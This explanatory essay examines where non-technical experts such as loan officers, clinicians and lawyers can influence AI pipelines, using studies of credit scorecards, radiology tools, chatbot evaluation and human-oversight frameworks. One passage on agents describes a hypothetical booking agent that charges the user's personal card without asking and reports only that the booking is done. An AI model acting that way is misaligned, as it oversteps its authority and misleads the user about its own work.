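# Designing intervention points for non-technical domain experts in AI pipelines

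## AI pipelines and the experts who use their outputs

An AI pipeline is the chain of steps that leads from raw data to an output someone acts on, such as a credit score used in a loan decision, a draft note for a patient's record, or a marked-up contract. Engineers and data scientists build most of the chain. Loan officers, clinicians and lawyers usually encounter it at the end, when they receive the score or draft and have to decide what to do with it. An intervention point is a place in the pipeline where one of these experts can see what is happening and change the result in the terms of their own work, provided that the change takes effect.

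Domain experts are qualified in the field that uses the output. "Non-technical" means only that they do not program or train models. A credit analyst may be fluent in ratios and spreadsheets, and a clinician may read trial statistics every week, but neither can alter a model's code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) groups finance, healthcare and law because all three demand long professional training, handle confidential data, carry high legal risk and require decisions that people can explain.

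Some experts work on the teams that build these systems. Zhang, Muller and Wang (2020), in *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?*, surveyed 183 IBM employees in early 2019 about who took part in each stage of a project, from planning and data cleaning to training, evaluation and reporting. Domain experts were active at every stage and most prominent in evaluating and communicating results. The teams mostly used programmers' tools. Respondents named Jupyter Notebook (a page that mixes code with its results) 66 times, the code-sharing site GitHub 56 times and the programming language Python 42 times, compared with 22 mentions of Excel. The respondents came from the company's data-science chat channels, and some engineers and researchers also counted themselves as domain experts. A loan officer whose bank buys a finished score is much further removed from the development process.

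### A credit score, step by step

A credit score comes from a predictive model, which takes facts about a case and returns a number or a category. Building the model starts with choosing what to predict. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, call this step problem formulation. A bank wants to lend to creditworthy people, but no database records creditworthiness directly, so the team predicts something it can count, such as missed payments.

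Small differences in how a bad outcome is defined can change how a borrower is classified. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) explain in *Credit Scores* that conventional US scores predict whether a consumer will fall 90 or more days behind on any debt within eight quarters. For the car-loan model in *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024), a bad loan was one that fell at least 60 days behind within its first 18 months. A borrower who falls 70 days behind in month ten and then catches up would count as a failure under the second definition but not under the first, if nothing else goes wrong.

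Data scientists and managers usually settle such definitions, partly on the basis of convenience. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes a car-finance project to find good sales leads. The company decided that a good lead was one a dealer could finance. Dealers had their own procedures for approving special financing, but in one version of the project "financeable" came to mean a credit score above 500. A dealer's finance manager who saw only the finished list would have had no sign of this substitution.

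At the data stage, a lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, so its training data leave out everyone it turned away. A model trained only on accepted applicants does worse on the full range of applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) addresses this problem by assigning estimated outcomes to rejected applicants. Loan officers therefore shape the model unintentionally through their past approvals, and they have no say in how the team uses the records.

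In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) show the remaining steps on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, with ten variables per borrower. They removed age and number of dependants on ethical grounds, then divided each remaining variable into bands. They gave every band a "weight of evidence", which compares the band's share of all borrowers who repaid with its share of all who defaulted. In their training data, people with monthly incomes of 9,900 or more made up about 13.7 per cent of those who repaid and 8.7 per cent of those who defaulted. The band's weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.45, and a positive value indicates lower risk.

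Experts can use their judgement at this stage to decide where one band ends and the next begins. Poretschkin and Naeven built the scorecard twice. In one version, an algorithm chose the bands and the variables. In the other, they set the bands by hand using tables of default rates, and dropped variables whose bands they could not explain intuitively. Both versions had to follow the same rules, such as a minimum of 5 per cent of borrowers in each band.

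The next step is to train the model, a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a sum *z*, and converts *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). The researchers found the weights with scikit-learn, a Python library that a loan officer would normally have no access to.

The team tested both scorecards on the 30 per cent of the data kept out of training. A common measure is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The automated scorecard scored 0.852 and the handmade one 0.850. The gap was wider on average precision (0.374 against 0.360), which is more sensitive to how well a model picks out the few defaulters. Setting the bands by hand therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this dataset, but researchers set them and no loan officer took part.

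The last technical step converts the model into points. One scorecard that Poretschkin and Naeven present gives 8 points to an applicant who has never been 30 to 59 days late, and subtracts 13 for one such delay and 29 for two or more. On the scale they use in both worked examples, 20 extra points double the odds of repayment, so the 37-point difference between the best and worst of these records makes the odds about 3.6 times as high.

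A loan officer can read a card like that, but many never see one. Albanesi and Vamossy note that the big US consumer scores are proprietary, and that the law requires their makers to disclose the four most important factors but does not require them to disclose performance figures. Vendors may withhold code, data and methodology even from the bank, as US regulators note in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators also write that input from a model's users can supply business context during development, but the guidance is not binding.

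How much a loan officer can do with the score depends on the employer. At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, staff decided alone from 2016 to 2020 and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to the slides *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Loan officers then returned, and *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines what they add when they make decisions based on the model's recommendations.

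### What it means to optimise a target

An optimisation target is the measurable quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. Suppose a supplier sells goods on credit and wants a model to predict which customers will pay late. For each past invoice, the model gives a probability of lateness, and the software computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model put the chance of lateness at 20 per cent and the customer did pay late, the penalty is 1.61. If it had put the chance at 60 per cent, the penalty would have been 0.51. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until the average penalty across all invoices stops falling.

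Suppose two customers each have a 20 per cent chance of paying late, but one buys the same small amount every year while the other is opening new shops and will soon triple its orders. The supplier's credit manager would accept some risk to keep the second customer, but the formula gives both the same penalty because it does not include future sales. Adding past orders as an input would not change this, because the model would use them only to the extent that they helped distinguish late payers from punctual ones.

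In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied companies that sell to other businesses on credit and use an outside firm's model, which classifies payments as "late" or "timely". Lenders at these companies received the model's recommended credit limit as a single figure that they could not adjust within the system, and some had employers who required them to follow it strictly. When the researchers gave half of the companies a way to adjust the figure, those companies took on more credit risk with customers whom rivals were also courting, and their later sales orders rose more than those of the other half. The researchers suggest that people may weigh several aims where a model has one, but they caution that they could not observe the lenders' incentives directly.

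### A drafted note or contract review, step by step

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. The written instructions it receives are called the prompt. A hospital might use a language model to turn the transcript of a consultation into a note with the usual headings. A law firm might use one to compare a supplier's contract with the firm's standard terms and list the clauses that differ.

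The company that makes the model first trains it on a very large body of text. The target is similar to the one in the invoice example, since the penalty depends on the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that came next. Hospitals and law firms normally have no part in this step. A clinician cannot see the training text, and the target does not measure whether a note is safe to act on.

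Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. People may write good answers for the model to imitate, or compare answers it has already produced. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, describes how this worked for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The developers then broke each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. Developers can use such comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Shi argues that researchers too often treat the annotators' interface as a technical detail, although it affects the quality of the judgements they collect. Clinicians and lawyers can do this ranking if a developer recruits them, but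 confidentiality makes it harder because the most useful examples are real patients' notes and clients' contracts.

The developer then writes the prompt, often with help from the customer's technical staff. A standing instruction for clinical notes might be "List every medicine with its dose, and do not add a diagnosis that the clinician did not mention." A doctor could write that instruction as well as any engineer, but the product's design often prevents her from doing so, because only the vendor or an administrator can open the settings that hold the standing prompt. Some developers also have software try many wordings and keep the one that scores best on a test, so the prompt is optimised for whatever that test measures.

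A drafted note is harder to evaluate than a credit score because no later event shows whether the note was good, as it does when a borrower repays or defaults. Developers can ask experts to grade a sample of drafts, which is slow and expensive, or use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores each draft using the source material and a list of criteria. A judge can grade thousands of drafts overnight. But if its criteria cover completeness and organisation and leave out whether the patient's main worry appears in the note, a draft that omits the worry can still score full marks. Once developers start choosing prompts or models by the judge's score, they are optimising for a measure that doesn't penalise this omission.

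Some systems produce the output in one pass, while others work as agents, in which a language model carries out several steps with tools such as a search engine or a document store. An agent reviewing a contract might identify the contract type, fetch the matching template, compare the clauses, look up how the firm settled similar points before and draft the changes. If it fetches the wrong template, the mistake carries through every later step, and a lawyer who sees only the finished mark-up has to work backwards to find the mistake.

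At the end, the clinician edits the note and signs it, or the lawyer accepts some changes and rejects others. Experts can change more here than with a credit score, because the output is in their own working language and they can rewrite any line. Their edits affect only that document, however, unless the developer collects them and uses them to revise the prompt or retrain the model. In US banking, the 2026 guidance that advises involving users doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, because the regulators considered both new and quickly changing.

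### Where an expert can step in

Domain experts can intervene in these pipelines in seven ways. A label or a criterion can affect every output that follows, while an override changes one decision. Six of the interventions act on steps covered in the two walkthroughs above. The seventh, correctable concepts, requires a model that first predicts properties that have a meaning in the expert's field, such as whether an X-ray shows a narrowed joint, and then computes its final output from them.

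| Kind of intervention | Place on the pipeline | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Training data, fine-tuning and test sets | Judges single examples, such as whether a clause is risky |
| Criteria | Fine-tuning and evaluation | Writes and weights the points on which a person or an LLM judge scores a draft |
| Plain-language instructions | The prompt | States in ordinary words what the system should and should not do |
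| Correctable concepts | Between the input and the final prediction | Corrects a property that the model got wrong, after which the model recomputes its output |
| Staged review | Between the steps of a longer task | Approves, edits or rejects the work at a checkpoint before the next step begins |
| Overrides | Between the output and the action | Adjusts the recommendation or decides against it |
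| Referral of cases | Where the system either decides a case or hands it over | Decides the cases that the system passes on |

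## How optimisation leaves experts without a say

Loan officers, clinicians and lawyers often have few of these seven openings, or none. One explanation traces the shortage to optimisation itself, in an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pipelines keep whatever scores best on a measurable target.
2. Part of what experts know is missing from that target.
3. Changing the target, the data or a model's weights takes technical tools that these experts do not use.
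4. Experts can therefore comment on a system but cannot steer it.

Most of the evidence comes from field studies, in which researchers spent months with a few teams or interviewed a few dozen people. These studies can show in detail how experts lose influence, but not how often it happens.

### Keeping what scores best

Experts have no say within the training step by design, because the software changes a model's weights only to improve the score. People make the decisions around that step, such as which model to buy or release, and they could base them on something other than the score.

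In practice they often start from the score too. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) followed 23 managers in a US hospital's radiology department for 11 months as they assessed five AI tools for reading scans. Most of the managers were doctors who still read scans every day or week, yet they picked out the tools largely on published accuracy. For most of the tools, accuracy was reported using the same ranking measure as for the credit scorecards above, on which 1.0 is perfect. A tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray had a reported score of 0.989. One that looks for cancer on mammograms had 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than the radiologists' score in the same comparison. Two of the five tools came from top entries in international competitions, where organisers typically rank entries by scores of this kind.

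There are exceptions. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day public competition in October 2025 in which 80 people in 29 teams built predictive models for 17 problems in six industries, including healthcare, insurance and retail banking. Some entrants chose a model that scored slightly lower on their own checks because they suspected that the higher-scoring one had fitted quirks of its training data. But their only aim was still the best result on the organisers' hidden test data. The handmade credit scorecard in the previous section is a better exception, since its makers dropped variables they could not explain and ended up with slightly lower accuracy.

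### What the target leaves out

Sometimes the target itself leaves out something an expert knows, as it left out customers' future orders in the trade-credit example. In other cases the target is adequate, but the model lacks expert knowledge that would help it reach that target.

The competition mostly illustrates this more easily fixed problem. On the healthcare problems, several entrants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and added measures of stability and recovery. On other problems, entrants added business rules such as credit-risk thresholds and conditions on the number of credit inquiries. These additions improved the models' scores. Several teams also reported that their results got worse when they uncritically accepted an approach suggested by an AI system.

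Luo and colleagues also ran AI systems with no human help. They asked five language models to write a complete program for each problem in one attempt, and gave three agents ten minutes per problem to write, run and revise code. The best agent, a data-analysis tool called MorphMind, would have ranked ninth among the 29 teams. It scored 0.510, where 1 means first place in every problem. The best human team, which could use AI, scored 0.860. The median team scored 0.156, partly because skipped problems counted as zero.

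These results are weak evidence of how often domain knowledge matters in real data. The organisers generated the data, moved important information into images and documents, and checked that standard methods did badly without it. The teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem, while the agents had ten minutes. The report treats the entrants as data scientists, so it also doesn't establish whether a nurse or a bank's credit analyst could have contributed the same knowledge without programming.

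The radiology study comes closer to the premise, because the problem there lay in the "ground truth", the developers' term for the answers that defined success. All five tools disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them on its own cases. The brain-tumour tool, which is supposed to outline tumours on scans, included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Looking for reasons, the managers found that the experts who labelled the mammograms had seen only the current image, because the developers wanted people and software to work from the same information. Radiologists normally compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice.

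Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between "know-what", the answer an expert can write down, and "know-how", the practices that lead to it. A label records only the answer. If the expert had to reach that answer without her usual practices, a model can match the labels closely and still be of little use to her.

But the pilots don't prove that missing know-how caused the poor results. The hospital judged the tools mainly against labels from one or two of its own radiologists, and the managers wondered whether their local standards differed from the developers'.

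### Commenting without steering

The survey of IBM employees described earlier showed that data-science teams work mainly in programmers' tools, but the developers of a university chatbot built other tools for their experts. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week ethnography of this team of three developers. The lead researcher joined the team in the summer of 2025, observed its work for 70.8 hours, and interviewed developers and experts. The chatbot was meant to advise lecturers on teaching, and the experts were mostly professional teaching consultants. Because the evidence comes from one team in education, it applies to finance, law or medicine only by analogy.

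The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but gave up the idea because recording would have required consent and might have damaged the trust that consultations depend on. Four staged conversations produced too little material, and the transcripts needed heavy editing. The team then built a simulator in which software played a lecturer with a teaching problem and the expert typed advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour and working at their own pace, used it to produce more than 130 dialogues. They didn't need to program, but one could manage only two or three problems at a time because they felt so repetitive.

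The developers decided that 130 dialogues were enough for testing but too few for fine-tuning, so they generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on the experts' dialogues and trained the chatbot on those. They did not have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and looked only at the chatbot's answers after training. Much of the experts' influence on the model therefore came through imitations of their advice that no expert had approved.

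Experts had a more direct role in setting the evaluation criteria. The team planned to use an LLM judge and had drafted criteria from online guidance, but found them too generic. It held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who could edit the criteria in a shared document. The experts saw examples of the chatbot's answers next to the judge's scores, noticed which scores they disagreed with, and rewrote descriptions and rating scales. But they could not rerun the judge with the new wording to see whether the scores changed. Their revisions remained small, and one expert said afterwards that they should have been able to edit the criteria live and see the effect.

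Technical access was only part of the difficulty. Some experts struggled to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot, and one wanted to see the draft beforehand because it took time to connect the criteria with their own work. A button that reran the judge would have helped more with the confusion about what was being assessed than with the need for time.

After the workshops, the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. Reading whole conversations and justifying every rating was tedious, so the developers took over the rating. They believed they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. They also tried different instructions for the judge until its rankings came closer to the ratings people had given by hand.

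The developers then compared their chatbot with a standard GPT model. The technical lead explained that if nearly all the scores on a criterion were perfect, the criterion might be unimportant and they would try another. This is a sensible way to find differences between two models, but a team that selects criteria this way could drop an essential standard, such as keeping a client's confidences, because both models meet it. The team could then fail to notice when a later version breaks that standard.

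The experts still had some influence, since the developers used the criteria to find weaknesses and adjust the model. But the experts could not test a change themselves or decide which changes the developers kept. Szymanski and colleagues stopped observing before the chatbot went into regular use, so the study cannot show whether giving the experts more control would have produced better advice.

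Programming may become a smaller obstacle. In the data-science competition, a language model could write a working program from a description of the task, which suggests that a credit analyst could one day build a simple model this way. She would still need the bank's data and permission to use the result. At the hospital, even managers who ran AI research projects could not simply adjust an approved tool, because US rules at the time required new approval for any change to the model.

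### Alignment as something done to a model

Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend. One common method is the fine-tuning on people's comparisons described earlier. Shi compares six interfaces for collecting such feedback. One of them, DxHF, breaks two long answers into claims and links the similar ones so that a person can compare the answers more easily. Yet the person still only picks the better answer, and all six interfaces turn people's judgements into comparisons or rankings. If a doctor preferred one draft note because it mentioned a drug allergy, the developers would see her choice but not her reason.

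Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, criticise this kind of training because it "operates on the model as its object". They write the behaviour of a system in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights. S is everything built around the model, including the prompt, memory, tools and screen. C is the setting, including the users, the task and oversight arrangements.

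Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems will behave differently even though the model is identical, so testing the model alone cannot reveal the difference. A pharmacist may have no chance of changing the model, but she can say which questions the system should ask first. A developer who treats alignment as finished once the model has passed its tests has little reason to ask her.

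The same researchers had two trained coders examine 16 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. None of the benchmarks scored whether a model's output helps the user check it. Only one of the 11 in the main audit earned partial credit for measuring users' control over how the model reaches an answer. The audit covers only what the tests measure, so products may well offer controls that no benchmark rewards. But if developers mostly keep what scores best, they have less incentive to build such controls.

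Adding an instruction does not reliably close the gap. In a separate experiment with three models and 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that a prompt asking for help with verification raised one model's rating for such help to the maximum but made no measurable difference to another's.

### Objections to the argument

Experts already shape these systems through the data, as loan officers do through their past approvals, but developers decide what form the contribution takes. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of 112 machine-learning publications, found that authors often left expertise undefined and tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, for example by having them annotate data. In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building systems for low-resource settings. The developers treated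 experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors who should carry out standardised tasks, and when the data were poor they blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or non-compliant. Experts in that position affect the model but have no way to object that the categories are wrong.

Some experts can change the categories. When the radiology managers tested a tool that moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue, they relabelled one condition, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases the tool would prioritise. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of the development of a hiring system at a large international organisation. The developers set out to get the experts "out the loop", but ended up alternating between excluding their knowledge and bringing it back in. The two groups learned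 from each other and developed a way of working that combined their knowledge. The conclusion that experts can comment but not steer therefore doesn't hold as a general rule.

Stronger models might also work out what experts want without being told. The competition gives this some support. On the same one-attempt procedure, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.183 and its newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.415, and the organisers expect that the gap between people and AI may narrow. But while a model can learn the normal range for a pulse from medical texts, it cannot learn that a customer plans to open new shops if the customer told only the credit manager and nobody recorded it.

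Experts also disagree. When the radiology managers examined the labels for the brain-tumour tool, they described quite different ways of outlining the same tumour, and their field had several accepted standards that gave different results. A model could reproduce any of them, but someone still has to choose which one the hospital should use.

The most serious objection is that an expert's judgement may be worse than the target. Lebovitz and colleagues cite medical research that estimates diagnostic errors occur in 10 to 20 per cent of cases, and note that radiologists miss up to 12 per cent of US breast cancers on the first mammogram. A radiologist may also give a different bone age for the same X-ray on another day. The hospital kept exploring three of the five tools after the disappointing pilots. One manager thought the existing method for measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost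 anything would be an improvement.

This is a good reason not to let experts make every final decision, but it is a weaker defence of targets that developers build from experts' labels, because the experts' mistakes become part of the target. If there is an independent outcome, such as a biopsy result, a team can check whether an expert's changes bring the system closer to it. Otherwise, the team has to weigh one imperfect judgement against another.

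### Exclusion through budgets, time and rank

Experts can also lose their say for reasons that have little to do with optimisation. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran compare two projects by AI developers they followed at a large New York fashion company from 2019 to 2023. In one, the developers built a tool to distribute about 5,000 products a week among roughly 180 stores. It worked well, and the company used it widely. In the other, the same developers tried to plan store staffing to raise the ratio of sales to payroll costs. They never found out how stores made these decisions, and senior managers stopped the project.

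Both projects had measurable goals, and the developers used the same methods to find and interview experts. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the company organised the experts' work. The staff who allocated products did little else, were clearly responsible for it, and went about it in similar ways. For store managers, scheduling was a side task. Responsibility for it was unclear and practice varied, so the developers went back and forth between groups that gave them conflicting accounts. The developers had no authority to make either set of experts give them time. Comparing two projects can't rule out other explanations, such as a harder problem in the second, but a measurable goal alone does not explain why only one group of experts had a say.

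Relations between colleagues also affect how well people understand a model. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including banks and healthcare firms. They described explaining a model as a negotiation between the people who build, test and use it, which starts while the team is still deciding what to build. An expert who joins only after release misses most of that negotiation, however clear the finished explanation is. Nearly all the interviewees were on the technical side, so the study provides less evidence about how a loan officer or a nurse sees the negotiation.

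In the chatbot project, the developers took over the rating and did not check the synthetic dialogues directly because of limited money and time. Trust also mattered. One consultant felt uneasy about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might one day do the same job, and the experts said they would have been less willing to help a commercial company. Similar distrust may lead some experts to hold back even when a developer offers them a say.

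Optimisation added to these pressures because fine-tuning required far more dialogues than 18 people could comfortably type, and comparing two models required more ratings than they could comfortably give. A larger budget would have eased both problems, but it would not have removed the need to turn the experts' judgement into scores, or stopped the developers from dropping a criterion because both models passed it. Optimisation itself therefore accounts for some of the experts' exclusion, but less than the four-step argument implies.

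The causes also need different remedies. If the workshop experts had been able to rerun the judge after each edit, they could have seen which edits mattered. Such a tool would not have saved the staffing project, where the developers could not establish whose knowledge they needed.

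## What counts as a usable point of intervention

The experts in the chatbot workshops could rewrite the criteria for the LLM judge but could not see whether a new wording changed any score, so it is debatable whether they had an intervention point. The working definition does not specify how much an expert must be able to see, or whether an option counts if nobody has time to use it. Researchers who study interfaces, human oversight and responsibility for autonomous machines have each answered part of the question.

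### Agreeing on the task, the method and the result

In ordinary software, a user chooses an operation, such as deleting a word. With a language model, she describes the outcome she wants and the system works out how to produce it. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interactive AI Alignment* that this calls for three kinds of alignment between user and system. Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should do, and process alignment is agreement on how. Evaluation alignment means helping the user check and understand what the system produced.

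Suppose a lawyer asks a contract tool to list the clauses that differ from the firm's standard terms. The firm may have several sets of standard terms, and two clauses can differ in wording but have the same legal effect. If the tool shows how it interpreted the request before it starts, she can correct any misunderstanding. She might also restrict which past contracts it consults. She can check the finished list more easily if each entry links to the clause.

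Terry and colleagues note that letting a system act before users check it can save effort when its output is easy to correct, but that users should confirm the specification first when an action is costly, unsafe or irreversible. The lawyer, for example, can discard a bad mark-up only if the tool hasn't already sent it to the other side.

Users often cannot control a model's real process because it works with numbers that mean nothing to them. One solution is a "surrogate process", a simplified version that they can edit. Terry and colleagues describe an experimental spreadsheet tool that turned a request into code and translated the code into plain-language steps. Users edited the steps, and the tool generated new code from them. People who tried it found that the steps helped them understand the code and find mistakes. An accountant could use a tool like this to change a calculation without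 reading the code.

*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) extends the framework to agents and shows that permission to carry out a task does not cover every choice along the way. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a flight. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card. It reports only that the booking is complete, so the user never learns that there was a decision to make.

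Both frameworks assume that the user gives the system a task of her own. They are less useful when, for example, a loan officer receives a score from a model her bank bought.

### Power, knowledge, self-control and intention

A loan officer in that position is closer to an overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions under which a person who supervises an AI system can reduce the risks it creates. All four must hold.

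The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard a tool's ranking of applicants and report problems to its supplier. "Pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or taking an action that everyone in the workplace ignores, do not count. An unattractive option, such as halting a production line, still does.

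She also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each available action would lead to. *Self-control* means that she can choose any available course of action and carry it through, which is difficult if she is exhausted or the job is too dull to hold anyone's attention. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*. A racist admissions officer could have all the power and knowledge required and use them to reject applicants of colour.

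Working conditions can undermine each of these. Someone with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not have time to find out what is wrong, and may be unable to use an override that is available only briefly. A recruiter who has to prevent unfair treatment but also invite only the highest-ranked candidates has a reason not to intervene. Sterz and colleagues also point out that accountability can either help or hinder oversight. It may make overseers more attentive, but someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

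The four conditions come from philosophical argument and earlier psychological research, and Sterz and colleagues did not test them on working overseers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, connects the conditions to how employers design jobs. For example, a stimulating task and some autonomy help people stay attentive, although good design cannot stop someone who intends to do the job badly.

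### Why being "in the loop" is not enough

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is mainly about weapons that select their own targets, but its account is meant to apply more widely. It argues that a person's presence in a process does not amount to control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may be the last step before an attack without having the information or options to influence it.

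They propose replacing presence with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons for acting. They illustrate the idea with an image classifier that had learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave good results on those photographs but would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which develops the account into design requirements for AI, compares proper tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature of the room.

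The same reasoning can show whether an expert has any influence. Suppose the final decision at a bank matched the model's recommendation in 98 per cent of loan applications. That could mean that the model is accurate and the loan officers are careful, or that the officers objected often and were ignored. Even if every decision was correct, an officer had an intervention point only if judging an application differently would have changed its outcome.

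Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A bank that buys a credit score can end up in a similar position if the vendor knows where the model fails but the loan officer who is responsible for the loan does not.

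Neither condition requires the system to respond to its user, since the relevant reasons may be those of designers, legislators or managers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a related worry, raised by the philosopher Veluwenkamp, that a system could track reasons without it being clear whose they are. Some reasons apply to everyone, for instance on the view that whatever makes the world better gives anyone a reason to act. Tracking alone therefore cannot settle who is responsible. An intervention point is a narrower idea, because the result must depend on a particular expert's judgement.

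### Five tests

Taken together, these accounts suggest five tests. At a usable intervention point, a domain expert:

1. sees enough of the case and of the system's work to form her own judgement;
2. can act in the terms of her own work, without programming;
3. changes the result by acting;
4. has the time and the authority to act;
5. can tell what her change did.

"The result" may be the current decision or many later ones. A new criterion for an LLM judge may take weeks to affect any drafts, and the delay makes it harder to tell what the change did. Developers can shorten the wait by rerunning the system on saved examples and showing the expert which outputs changed.

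Time is fairly easy to check, since an employer can compare how long a careful review takes with how long its staff have. Authority is harder to check because it depends on more than a written rule. If a bank allows overrides but marks loan officers down for making them, the officers have less authority than the rule suggests. The list omits fitting intentions because they belong to the person rather than to the point of intervention, although a badly chosen performance measure can damage them too.

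Sterz and colleagues ask that an overseer know in advance what an intervention would lead to. We go a little further and require that the expert can also tell afterwards what her change did. Seeing the effect allows her to correct her own mistakes. It also allows her to recognize pseudo-options, which are disconnected controls that she could not otherwise distinguish from working ones.

Most real arrangements pass these tests only to some degree. Even when an arrangement passes them all, an expert with full information and authority can replace a good decision with a bad one, so the effect on results has to be measured separately.

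### Explanation, feedback, approval and appeal

Vendors and employers sometimes offer experts an explanation of the output instead of a way to change it. A list of the factors that lowered a credit score, for example, may help a loan officer see what the model did. But as Terry and colleagues observe, knowing why a system produced an output is slightly different from being able to verify it. The list may show that two late payments reduced the score, while the officer wants to know whether the payments were really late. If she finds that they weren't, she still needs a way to correct the record.

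Explanations also often fail to help experts. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed research on experts such as physicians and social workers and found that they often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task. Some explanations made people rely too heavily on the system. She also studied scientists and the developers of their AI tools, and argues that useful explanations have to come from continuing collaboration between the two groups.

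Feedback is information that an expert gives to someone else, who decides what to do with it. It becomes an intervention when the expert's comment reliably leads to a change in the system and the expert can see the outcome. The teaching consultants gave feedback when they rated the chatbot's answers, and came closer to intervening when they edited the criteria.

Approval can be an intervention point if the expert is free to refuse and refusal stops the output. But a doctor who can only accept or reject a draft note can't correct a single wrong dose, and if rejecting it means writing the whole note herself, she has a strong reason to accept it. People who have to approve one request after another may also stop reading them.

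An appeal starts after the decision and usually depends on the affected person noticing a mistake and having the energy to pursue it. The reviewer may have the full file, enough time and the power to reverse the decision. But unless someone also changes the system, it will keep making the same mistake.

### A button, a label and a signature

Whether a thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer is a usable intervention point depends on what happens after the click. A lawyer who presses it on a draft clause and sees nothing happen has a way to act, but no evidence that it changes anything. The developer may later use thousands of these clicks for fine-tuning, but hers would be one label with a small effect she couldn't see. If her firm had each press send the draft to a colleague who maintained the tool's instructions, and he told her when he changed them, the button would be a slow but usable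 intervention point.

A labeller who never sees the model may have far more influence than someone who overrides single decisions, but she often doesn't know what the developers will use her labels for and cannot find out what her labels changed. The mammogram labellers in the radiology study had this problem and also saw too little of the case, because they worked without earlier scans. So although they influenced the model, they did not have a usable point of intervention.

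The third case involves a doctor's signature on denied insurance claims. In 2023, the US news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the health insurer Cigna handled certain claims. Cigna kept a list, known as PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, software marked it for denial and passed it to one of the company's doctors. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

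According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them. It told ProPublica that it created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after patients had received care.

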